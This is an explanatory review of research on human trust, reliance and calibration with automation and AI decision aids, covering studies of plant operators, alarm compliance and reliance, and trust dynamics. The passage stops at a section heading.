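# Trust and reliance in studies of machine operators and in studies of people deciding with AI

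## What do trust, reliance and calibration mean when a person works with a machine?

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process. Later research on artificial intelligence has largely kept the review's vocabulary. People sometimes rely on automation too much and sometimes too little. Lee and See describe the pilots of an Airbus A320 who did not take manual control even as the autopilot crashed the aircraft, and the crew of a cruise ship, the *Royal Majesty*, who let it drift off course for 24 hours after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped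 them.

In this literature, an operator is a person who runs or supervises a machine and can take over from it. For example, an operator might be in charge of a pump that has to keep the pressure in a pipe between two limits, and could switch between manual and automatic control at any time. Laboratory plants work in much the same way. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes one that Lee and Moray used in the early 1990s, a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant with three subsystems. Participants could put each subsystem under manual or automatic control.

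A person reading a medical scan may first see a label, tumour or no tumour, from a machine learning model, which is a program that has learned from past cases to predict the answer for a new one. The person then looks at the scan and decides. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, call this AI-assisted decision making. They explain that a person makes the final decision partly because a model's prediction is never guaranteed to be right in a particular case.

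The controller keeps running the pump if the operator does nothing, but the patient has no diagnosis until the reader acts. The operator also sees within minutes whether the pressure is holding, whereas Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) point out in *Misplaced Trust* that feedback on a model's accuracy is rarely immediate in real use, if it comes at all. But when a tool offers a single answer that the person can only accept or reject, Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, see the same supervisory arrangement that the older research on automation studied.

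### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is behavior, such as leaving a pump on automatic or writing down a model's label as the diagnosis.

Earlier authors often did not distinguish trust from reliance. Lee and See found that some defined trust as an expectation, some as a willingness to act, and some as the resulting act or state of risk. They separated these meanings using Ajzen and Fishbein's psychological framework, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. An operator may believe that the controller has held the pressure steady all week, feel confident in it and intend to switch it on, but still run the pump by hand because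 a sudden fault leaves no time to engage it. Another may doubt the controller but leave it on because other jobs need attention. A researcher who used the position of the switch as a measure of trust would mistake the effects of workload or self-confidence (the operator's belief in their ability to do the job without the machine) for effects of trust.

Research on AI has often failed to distinguish trust from reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two experiments on explainable AI (XAI), which aims to show people why a model gave its answer. Lai and Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and found that explanations increased trust, which they measured as the share of reviews on which people followed the model's prediction. Cheng and colleagues showed people how an algorithm decided on university admissions, and found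 no change in trust as measured by a survey scale. The two experiments may have measured different things, which would explain why their findings seem to conflict. Suresh and colleagues deliberately measured trust as agreement with a model's recommendations because they wanted to capture actual behaviour, which Lee and See would call reliance.

The idea that trust involves vulnerability comes from research on trust between people, where the most widely used definition, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. Lee and See reason that trust comes into play only when a person depends on the agent for something they want. An operator who leaves a pump controller on risks a burst pipe, while someone watching the same pump on a training video may predict its behaviour just as well but has nothing at stake. Chancey and colleagues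 (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, turned this idea into a testable claim that trust can explain how a machine's errors change an operator's behaviour only if the operator has a salient choice and depending on the machine carries some risk.

This is a problem for much laboratory work. In *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, Tim Miller (2022) argues that a study of trust has to expose its participants to some loss and make them aware of it. Zhang and colleagues did so by paying participants 5 cents for each correct prediction and deducting 2 cents for each wrong one, on top of a base payment of $3. That stake is very small compared with a missed tumour, and most of the harm from mislabelling a real scan falls on the patient rather than the person reading it.

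Some philosophers deny that anyone can trust a machine. They argue that people can only rely on it, because it does not understand that they are vulnerable and cannot betray them. Scharowski and colleagues report this objection but leave it open. It matters less for experiments than it might seem, because Lee and See's definition of trust requires only an expectation of help toward a goal, and researchers can ask people about that expectation whether or not they call it trust.

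Lee and See list three kinds of information on which the expectation can rest: performance (what the automation has done so far), process (how it works and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A pump operator can often learn something about all three. For the scan reader, process is the hardest to learn about. Alarcon and Capiola explain in *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025) that many current models have so many internal steps that nobody could follow them, even with complete information.

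### Misuse and disuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave the two failures of reliance their usual names, misuse for overreliance on automation and disuse for neglecting or underusing it. They also used the term abuse for designers and managers automating a job without due regard for the people who have to work with the result. Dzindolet and colleagues, in their report for the US Army Research Laboratory, restated misuse and disuse as decision rules. Disuse is failing to rely on an aid when relying on it would bring the larger gain or the smaller loss, and misuse is relying on it when the person would do better alone.

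They also measured misuse and disuse in experiments from around 2000. In one, participants saw about 200 slides of terrain for three quarters of a second each, and roughly half the slides contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid marked each slide "present" or "absent" before the participant answered; depending on the group, it was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time. Participants erred on 27 per cent of the slides that the aid got wrong and on 13 per cent of those it got right, so misuse outweighed disuse. This task, deciding with a machine's label in view, is very close to the scan reader's. In related experiments the label appeared only after participants had answered. They could then earn cafeteria coupons for correct answers on ten randomly chosen slides, and chose whether their own answers or the aid's would count. Even among those who had learned that the aid did far better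 than they had, 81 per cent chose their own. These are separate studies with different measures, so they do not isolate the effect of timing, but they show that people can misuse an aid in one arrangement and disuse the same kind of aid in another.

Recent work on AI uses new terms for misuse and disuse. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) equates misuse with over-reliance and disuse with under-reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

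Over-reliance in AI studies means something slightly different from misuse in the older studies of machine operators. Suppose a scan reader working alone gets 80 scans in 100 right, the model gets 90 right, and the reader can't tell which ten the model got wrong. By Dzindolet and colleagues' rule, the reader should follow the model on every scan, and doing so is not misuse. Under the newer definition, the same reader over-relies ten times, once for each model error. Raees and Papangelis accept this consequence because they regard following an accurate system on everything as merely going along with it. Either definition is workable, but a rate of over-reliance from an AI experiment is not a rate of misuse in the older sense, because it includes errors the person may have had no way to avoid.

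### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Appropriate reliance depends partly on how well trust matches what the machine can do, and Lee and See describe that match in three ways. Their terms are easiest to understand if we represent trust as a percentage, such as the share of hours in which the operator expects the controller to hold the pressure.

Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the machine's capability. If the controller holds the pressure in 95 hours out of 100, an operator who expects 95 has well-calibrated trust. One who expects 99 overtrusts it, and one who expects 70 shows what Lee and See call distrust. The idea goes back to Muir, who wrote in 1987 that a supervisor "must learn to calibrate his trust" to the machine's trustworthiness and then use the machine accordingly (quoted in Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022, *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*).

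Resolution is how finely trust separates more capable automation from less capable. Suppose three controllers hold the pressure in 65, 80 and 95 hours out of 100, and an operator expects 78, 80 and 82. The operator's trust is exactly right on average, but it varies by only 4 points while capability varies by 30, so the operator will treat the worst controller almost like the best.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. Suppose the controller succeeds in 99 per cent of hours in steady running and 70 per cent of hours during start-up, and one hour in ten is a start-up. Its overall success rate is then about 96 per cent. An operator who expects 96 per cent at all times has low functional specificity, because that figure is a little low for steady running and much too high for start-up, when the operator's readiness to intervene would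 help most. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes over time. If sediment clogs a sensor and the controller's success rate falls to 50 per cent for an afternoon, trust with high temporal specificity falls that afternoon and recovers when someone has cleaned the sensor.

A person's expectation can also match a machine's performance by luck. An operator who expects 95 per cent from a controller only because a brochure promised it is well calibrated if the controller achieves that figure. Miller, following a definition by Jacovi and colleagues, calls trust warranted only when the machine's trustworthiness causes it. To check for this, researchers have to vary how good the machine is and see whether trust changes with it.

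For the scan reader, calibration has come to demand more. Zhang and colleagues want people to calibrate trust case by case, relying on the model for one scan and setting it aside for the next. An overall success rate is little help with this. Cancro and colleagues point out that knowing a model scored 99 per cent in testing does not tell anyone whether the current case is the one in a hundred that it gets wrong. In Lee and See's terms, such trust has very high specificity. It requires some sign that distinguishes one case from another, such as a confidence score for each prediction.

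Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems but object to its use where goals and options are themselves unclear. Calibration requires that somebody can tell whether the machine was right. A pressure gauge shows this for the pump, and a biopsy may show it for the scan. In Benk and Sokol's own example, a hiker in fog follows a tool's correct advice about the shortest path, gets caught in a storm without shelter and is injured. The tool was trustworthy about the path's length, but length was the wrong thing to ask about.

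### How often a warning is right

Much of the research on operators concerns alarms, where calibration takes some arithmetic. When there is a fault, a warning system can sound (a hit) or stay silent (a miss). When there is no fault, it can sound (a false alarm) or stay silent (a correct silence). Suppose the pump's alarm makes 1,000 checks, and a fault is present in 50 of them. The alarm sounds on 90 per cent of the checks with a fault and 10 per cent of those without.

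| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 45 hits | 5 misses | 50 |
| No fault | 95 false alarms | 855 correct silences | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The operator hears 140 alarms, and 45 of them are real. An alarm is therefore right 32 per cent of the time, while silence is right in 855 cases out of 860, or 99.4 per cent. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) use the standard names for these figures, the positive predictive value (hits divided by all alarms) and the negative predictive value (correct silences divided by all silences). They expect operators to learn these two values from experience, rather than the 90 per cent hit rate and 10 per cent false-alarm rate that an engineer would quote.

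Both values depend on how common faults are, which is a property of the plant rather than the alarm. If b is the share of checks with a fault, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is right is bh / (bh + (1 − b)f). With a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, an alarm would be right 90 per cent of the time if half of all checks had faults. With 50 faults in 10,000 checks, it would sound 1,040 times and be right 45 times, or about 4 per cent. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made the same point about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive system with a low false alarm rate will give mostly false warnings. Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and blame designers who ignore the base rate when they set the trade-off between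 false alarms and misses.

So a well-calibrated operator needs two levels of trust in one device, about 32 per cent for its alarms and 99 per cent for its silences. Its overall accuracy, 900 correct outcomes in 1,000, does not match either figure. Answering every alarm can still be the better choice, even though most are false. If ignoring a fault is ten times as bad as making a needless inspection, answering all 140 alarms wastes 95 inspections, while ignoring them all is as bad as wasting 450. Alarm researchers use "compliance" for acting when the alarm sounds and "reliance", in a narrow sense, for holding off while it is silent.

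The same table would work for the scan reader, with "tumour" in place of the alarm and "no tumour" in place of silence. The scan reader can always check the label against the scan, but operators sometimes have only the alarm. Manzey and colleagues give the example of a remote smoke detector.

### The claim of neglect

Some researchers say that machine operators have been studied far more closely than people who decide with a model's predictions, although the two situations have much in common. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that trust calibration had a literature for automation but was "not well understood in the context of AI systems". Alarcon and Capiola similarly complained in November 2025 that only limited research had drawn on the classic principles of human-machine interaction to understand the users of AI. They cite a finding that fewer than 1 per cent of studies of explainable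 AI involved users. That percentage is weak evidence on its own, since many user studies can still be a small share of a field's very large technical output. Benk and Sokol, writing in 2026, call trust calibration the dominant framing of AI-assisted decision making, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that researchers have neglected it.

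## How does an operator's trust rise and fall with a machine's performance?

The older research on operators, which Alarcon and Capiola want students of AI to draw on, began largely in simulated food-processing plants. Lee and See call such a plant a microworld, a version of a real system that keeps the essentials but is simple enough for experiments. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt one from the late 1980s. Raw milk flows into a main vat, and a pump sends it on to a heater. A valve then sends milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius to the output vat, colder milk back to the main vat, and hotter milk, which has burned, to waste. The operator sets the steam by hand but can either type in the pump's flow rate or let an automatic controller match it to the incoming milk. The score is the share of the milk that comes out pasteurised, and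 the plant shuts down if the main vat runs dry.

In a plant like this, an experimenter can make a pump malfunction at a chosen moment and ask about trust straight afterwards. Lee and Moray did this in 1992 with their pasteurisation plant, whose three subsystems were two pumps and a heater. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the design. Participants ran 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. On trials 26 and 40, a pump began to respond inaccurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply when it failed.

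Lee and Moray then fitted a time-series equation, which predicts each rating from what came before it. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, an engineering report for the US Air Force, print the coefficients. With the products multiplied out, the equation is:

T(t) = 0.57 T(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1) − 0.74 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1)

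T is trust on a scale from 1 to 10, and P is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. F is the size of the fault, from 1 (a pump strays about 15 per cent from its setting) to 4 (about 35 per cent). The current trial is t, and the previous one is t−1.

If performance holds at 80 per cent with no faults, trust settles at about 9.1. If the largest fault occurs for a single trial, trust drops to 6.2, then climbs to 8.6 on the next trial and 8.8 on the one after. If the fault continues, trust keeps falling towards 5.0. A real fault would usually cut performance too, making the drop larger. While a fault lasts, trust can rise again in this equation only if performance improves. That fits Lee and See's summary of the experiments, in which trust fell under a chronic fault until operators understood it and learned to work around it.

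### Trust minus self-confidence

In 1994 Lee and Moray turned to the choice between automatic and manual control. They found that operators tended to use a controller when they trusted it more than they trusted their own ability to do the job, and to take over when the reverse was true. Their second equation has this form:

A(t) = φA(t−1) + a[T(t) − S(t)] + b + chance

A is the percentage of control the operator leaves to the automation, S is the operator's self-confidence, and b is the operator's general leaning for or against automation. The first term represents inertia, people's tendency to carry on as they did on the last trial.

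With φ = 0.5, a = 8 and b = 25, values chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy, an operator with trust of 8 and self-confidence of 5 settles at 98 per cent automatic use. A fault then lowers trust to 4, where it stays. Automatic use falls to 66 per cent on the next trial, then 50, then 42, and eventually settles at 34. A second operator, whose trust also falls from 8 to 4 but whose self-confidence is only 2, starts at 100 per cent and never goes below 82.

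*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, the dissertation by John Lee (1992) behind this work, reports that a model of this kind accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three controllers. Lee repeated the result in another experiment with different faults. These high percentages do not measure how much trust matters, because the model also includes each person's bias. In the form that Raeth and Reising give, it also includes the person's use of automation on the previous trial, so it would predict a good deal from habit alone.

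Evidence from other tasks supports the role of self-confidence. Lee and See describe an experiment in which a car navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. They also cite a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, whose participants had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well. According to Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, a small body of research suggests that when people can switch automation on and off, their choice depends on trust and self-confidence together, and not on the automation's accuracy or the task's difficulty. When automation is always present, accuracy and difficulty both matter. The first finding is a little surprising, since accuracy ought to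 influence the choice through trust.

### Trust, use and monitoring

Muir and Moray created the milk plant that Jieun Lee rebuilt. They ran two experiments on it, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), and found that operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even one that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component or to other systems. Trust therefore had some functional specificity, in the previous section's terms, but only down to the level of the component.

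Muir and Moray also reported that trust correlated strongly with use and inversely with monitoring. John Lee likewise found that operators checked untrusted automation more often. This is a sensible way to divide attention, but an operator who seldom looks at a trusted controller may miss its occasional faults, so trust can keep growing when it should not.

In Jieun Lee's replication, trust correlated with time on automatic at 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba trained for at least eight sessions and then ran the plant under nine conditions, four runs in each. The pump matched its setting exactly, ran 10 per cent high or varied at random, and its display was accurate, 10 per cent high or randomly wrong. Three students let the plant crash, which left nine for the analysis. The correlation covers 324 runs but only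 nine people, three of whom always used the automatic pump and three of whom never did. It therefore comes largely from differences between people, and is weak evidence that any one operator switches to or from automatic when trust changes.

Other results changed more in the replication. Muir and Moray had found that errors in the pump's control and errors in its display both lowered trust. In the replication, only the display had a clear overall effect, with average trust falling from 83 out of 100 when it was accurate to 75 when it was randomly wrong. The replication's students left the pump on automatic 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 11.67 per cent in the original. The journal version, *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021), concentrates on what early trust rests on. Muir and Moray had found that it rested on faith that the machine would cope in future.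 In the replication, dependability (how far the operator could count on the pump to do its job) was the best predictor of trust at every stage. FORRT, which keeps an atlas of replications, lists this one as failed. That is fair for the finding about faith but too sweeping for the link between trust and use, which reappeared in a weaker form.

### Errors with and without an explanation

In the plants, operators learned about a controller by using it. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) examined the effect of telling people why an aid makes mistakes. In three studies at Cameron University, students worked with the camouflaged-soldier slides described earlier. They initially considered the aid trustworthy. After watching it make mistakes, they distrusted it, even when it was reliable, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. The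 explanation raised both trust and reliance.

Explaining why the aid made errors raised people's trust in it even when the aid did not deserve that trust. People learn from such an explanation that the errors have a cause, but it may not help them spot the next one, and it can sound as convincing for a bad aid as for a good one.

Research on plants and vehicles shows why an explanation might work. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large but constant one, and that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance. An operator can compensate for a pump that always runs 10 per cent high by setting it lower, but can't do this for a pump whose error keeps changing. Knowing about a fault improves performance only when it leads to a correction of this kind, and the students looking at slides may not have had one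 to make.

### How trust changes from one trial to the next

Lee and Moray's participants saw very few faults. Yang and colleagues wanted to study many more, and to record whether the person could have managed without the aid. Their 75 participants, whose average age was 23, looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. In each of 40 later trials, they chose which of two pictures they had seen, saw an aid's recommendation, chose again, and learned whether their final choice was right. They then marked their trust on a line, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

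| First choice | Aid | Final choice | Mean change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |

The aid's errors moved trust more than its successes did. Yang and colleagues compared trials that differed only in whether the aid was right, and found moderately large differences in how far trust moved, of 0.66 and 0.62 standard deviations. These small changes added up to quite sensible group averages, with higher trust in groups that had a more reliable aid. After the last trial, average trust was 56.6 in the group whose aid was right 70 per cent of the time, 73.8 in the 80 per cent group and 81.6 in the 90 per cent group.

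The imbalance could arise without a bias against machines, although it is often interpreted as one. A person might keep a running estimate of the aid's success rate, moving it a fixed fraction of the way towards 100 after each success and towards 0 after each failure. An estimate of 75 is 25 points from 100 and 75 points from 0, so a failure would move it three times as far as a success. The averages in the table are fairly close to that ratio. However, the same rule predicts bigger drops in the 90 per cent group than in the 70 per cent group, and Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes. A running estimate may therefore explain part of the imbalance, but probably not all of it.

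Yang and colleagues also report an outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out. When participants had first chosen correctly and the aid was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if the final choice was wrong and by 3.7 if it was right (0.36 standard deviations). They call this irrational, since the aid's error was the same in both cases. But with only two pictures to choose from, participants who started out right could end up wrong only by switching to the aid's answer. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a bad outcome from the effect of having been misled.

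The third finding is a contrast effect, in which people judge the aid against their own performance. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when the person's initial answer had been wrong and by 1.2 when it had been right. The corresponding difference for wrong recommendations was weaker and did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. An aid that is right when its user is wrong has helped, so it makes some sense to give it more credit.

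The contrast effect also complicates the use of trust minus self-confidence. John Lee and Moray had treated the two as independent, with some statistical support. Yang and colleagues argue that they are probably linked, because a person's own success or failure at the task affects how their trust changes. An operator who makes a mistake that the automation avoids may gain trust and lose self-confidence at once, and both changes would raise the difference.

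### When a machine gets better

Lee and See, citing 1998 work by Fox and Boehm-Davis, report that when automation started out unreliable and then improved, people trusted and relied on it less in the later period. Trust held up better when reliability started high and then declined.

Part of the explanation is that an operator may not see all of a machine's performance. Suppose a controller fails on four of its first ten trials and then works perfectly for the next forty. Its success rate over all fifty is 92 per cent. An operator who switched it off after ten trials saw a rate of 60 per cent and will see nothing more while running the pump manually. The operator's low trust fits the evidence they have, but that evidence is out of date. Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust failed to recover fully in Lee and Moray's plant when the automation became reliable again. Operators can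 update their evidence by trying the controller now and then and accepting some lost output, and Lee and Moray noticed operators sacrificing performance to learn how the system behaved.

People can keep judging the accuracy of an aid that shows its recommendation on every trial, like the one in the picture task, even while they ignore its advice. The same is true of a system that marks possible targets on a display. In a plant, an operator has to switch the controller on to see it succeed, so two operators whose first impressions differ only slightly may end up trusting it very differently. Lee and See think this feedback between trust and use may explain why some people settle on fully automatic control and others on fully manual.

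Jieun Lee cites several driving simulator experiments in which trust returned completely after a failure, as drivers kept using a system that now worked. Operators in the plant studies had not kept using the automation, which may explain why their trust recovered only partly.

### Can it be rational to leave a good machine unused?

In 1993 Kirlik objected to treating disuse as a sign of distrust. As Lee and See relate it, the effort of setting up and engaging automation can outweigh its benefits, so that a person does better without it even when it is very capable and the person trusts it completely. If it takes 20 seconds to configure an autopilot that will save 15 seconds of steering, the pilot should steer manually. A questionnaire about trust would not predict that choice, and training the pilot to trust the autopilot more would make things worse.

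The objection is sound for such cases, and Lee and See accept it, treating effort, workload and time pressure as separate influences on reliance. But it does not explain much of the laboratory results. In the pasteurisation plants, switching on a controller took no more effort after a fault than before, yet operators changed how they used it. In Dzindolet and colleagues' earlier coupon experiment, people had nothing to configure, and most still did not choose the better performer.

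The objection is stronger without the point about effort. A fault makes a controller less useful, so any sensible operator will use it less, and the trust rating may reflect the fault without affecting use. Lee and Moray could not rule this out with their equations, because trust and performance fell together in their plant. Better evidence comes from experiments that change what people believe about a machine while the machine stays the same. In Dzindolet and colleagues' 2003 studies, the explanation increased reliance without making the aid more accurate. In *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000), participants could delegate a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another person, which was really the same controller. Trust and delegation were less closely linked for the supposed person. Lee and See define trust mostly as an expectation of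 help, so these beliefs are close to trust even if they are also estimates of usefulness.

### What students can show about professionals

Nearly all of these participants were students or other young adults, and few had ever run anything like a plant. When every participant meets the same fault on the same trial and trust drops straight afterwards, the fault probably caused the drop, and it would be surprising if faults did not lower professionals' trust at all. But professionals' trust may fall by a different amount, and they may take over from the machine more or less often. According to Lee and See, estimates of the reliability below which trust collapses range from 60 to 90 per cent across experiments, so no single figure from a student sample could serve as a design limit.

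Few studies directly compare professional operators with other people, and their results point in different directions. In work by Riley, students had more self-confidence than pilots, distrusted the automation more and handed fewer tasks over to it. Riley attributed this to the pilots' familiarity with automation. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people doing several tasks often missed the failures of a highly reliable system. They then found the same with experienced pilots and, separately, with rare faults. Professional experience may therefore change an operator's initial trust without preventing the neglect that high trust brings.

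Students in a simulated dairy also know that nobody will get hurt. Jieun Lee suggests this is one reason predictability mattered little in the replication, whereas a 2018 study of professional rail operators found it important. The simulated plants also leave out much of what an experienced worker relies on. One worker quoted by Lee and See used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and felt uneasy when a computer removed these signs.

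Raeth and Reising tried to adapt Lee and Moray's equations from the plant to a fighter cockpit. They added a term for danger and modelled two pilots. The "experienced" pilot had a longer memory for the system's past performance, and the "inexperienced" one reacted more sharply to each failure. They then ran both through an imaginary bombing mission. No real pilot took part, so the difference between the two came from the model's assumptions. Riley pointed out to them that the original plant ran at a much slower pace than combat flying. Lee and Moray's trials lasted about six minutes, while the imaginary mission required a new judgement every twelve seconds.

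## How do false alarms, misses and risk change what an operator does?

An alarm can err by giving a false alarm or by missing a fault, and its designer has to trade one error against the other. *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust* (Sato, 2020) attributes this trade-off to noisy sensor readings, which force the designer to choose how much evidence of a fault will set off the alarm. The less evidence the alarm requires, the fewer faults it misses but the more false alarms it gives. Two alarms with the same error rate can therefore be very different to work with.

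### Two responses to one alarm

In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, Meyer (2001) had students look for a visual signal in a task that resembled controlling a production process. They had a warning that was either on or off, and Meyer varied its validity and how close it appeared to what they were judging. The students improved with practice and partly adjusted to the warning's validity. But until the end of the experiment they kept responding to warnings that carried no information, and they did not make the best use of valid ones. Meyer suggested from these results that trust in a warning system might have two dimensions, compliance and reliance.

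In 2004 Meyer developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, this time describing compliance and reliance as two forms of response. One example is a cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburettor, which can stop an engine. A pilot complies by acting against the ice when the light comes on, and relies on the light, in the narrow sense, by doing nothing about ice while it is off.

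A sensible pilot would base compliance on how often the light is right when it is on, and reliance on how often it is right when it is off. More false alarms lower the first figure but barely change the second. In the pump example, twice as many false alarms would cut the chance that an alarm is right from 32 to 19 per cent, while silence would still be right 99 per cent of the time. More misses mainly make silence less informative. Researchers therefore expected false alarms to reduce compliance, with operators answering late or ignoring the alarm altogether. They expected misses to reduce reliance, with operators watching the instruments themselves and neglecting their other work.

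Meyer's two descriptions allow two different theories. If compliance and reliance are dimensions of trust, a pilot has one attitude towards the lit lamp and another towards the dark one, and false alarms weaken the first while misses weaken the second. If they are only forms of response, a pilot may have a single attitude towards the lamp, or may respond differently when it is lit and when it is dark for reasons that have little to do with trust.

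### False alarms can damage both

Some early experiments did not fit the expected pattern. Dixon and Wickens had pilots fly a simulated drone while an aid monitored four gauges for them. More misses affected only reliance, but more false alarms seemed to affect both compliance and reliance. A follow-up that tracked the pilots' eyes found that when false alarms were frequent, they looked more at the gauges and less at the flying task. The pilots typically encountered only two or three errors of one kind, which is too few for firm conclusions.

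Dixon, Wickens and McCarley ran a more sensitive test in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), which became a *Human Factors* article in 2007. They paid 32 University of Illinois students $9 an hour plus performance bonuses to do two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to hold a drifting ball in place at the top of the screen while monitoring a gauge below it that was deliberately hard to read. They had to combine a bar showing thousands with a needle showing hundreds, and press a key if the value was outside a safe range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800.

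After 20 practice trials, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left its safe range in half of them. One group had no aid. For the other three, a synthetic voice said "one" when the aid detected a failure. Dixon and colleagues told the students whether their aid was perfect and, if not, which kind of error it would make.

| Aid | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct silences | Alarm is right | Silence is right |
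|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 56% | 100% |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 | 100% | 56% |

The two imperfect aids were each right on 60 per cent of trials, but one erred only by giving false alarms and the other only by missing failures. Students whose aid gave false alarms had good reason to check the gauge when the voice spoke, but no reason to look at it before then. Students whose aid missed failures could press the key as soon as they heard the voice, but had to watch the gauge while it was silent.

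To measure reliance, the researchers looked at how well students controlled the ball in the opening seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm. A student who relied on the silent aid could concentrate on the joystick, so poor control at this point suggests the student was watching the gauge. To measure compliance, they timed responses to true alarms. They also calculated d′, which measures how well someone tells failures from normal readings and is 0 for guessing.

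| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to respond to a true alarm | 0.91 (same failures, no alarm) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| d′ | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Agreed with correct alarms | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreed with false alarms | – | – | 35% | – |
| Agreed with correct silences | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreed with misses | – | – | – | 5% |

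Misses did not visibly reduce compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid answered its alarms as fast as those with the perfect aid, and they caught 95 per cent of the failures it missed. False alarms made responses to true alarms about four times slower, and they also seem to have reduced reliance. Tracking error averaged 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone aid, though this difference was not statistically significant. The other two groups averaged no more than 131. Even on trials with no failure and no alarm, students whose aid gave false alarms tracked significantly worse than those with the perfect aid, apparently because they were checking a gauge they could safely have ignored.

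They also did worse at spotting failures than students with no aid. They agreed with about a third of the false alarms, so each reported roughly 11 failures that had not happened.

Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons why false alarms affected reliance. Frequent interruptions may disrupt tracking by themselves, and the voice spoke on 72 of the 80 trials with the false-alarm-prone aid but on only 8 with the miss-prone one. False alarms may also give an aid a general reputation for being wrong, because they are easier to notice than misses, which a student might discover only when the screen flashed red at the end of a trial. Finally, students may have looked at the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alarm, but that would have made their decisions faster, and they were slower.

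The size of these effects is uncertain because each group had only about eight students. Tracking error also shows only that students' attention had left the joystick, although the earlier eye-tracking results suggest it probably moved to the gauge. How much false alarms appear to reduce reliance also depends on the measure used. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid agreed with its correct silences 92 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the perfect aid, so agreement alone would have suggested that false alarms do not affect reliance.

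Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms hurt performance more than misses do. That holds for a task in which the operator can read the gauge directly and has no more to lose from a miss than from a false alarm. Someone who has only a smoke detector to rely on can't make up for its misses by looking harder.

They also wrote that the two errors affect "operator trust" differently, but they inferred trust from behaviour without asking anyone about it. Researchers have to measure trust separately from behaviour to find out whether an alarm's errors change an operator's response by changing the operator's trust.

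### How a mediation analysis works

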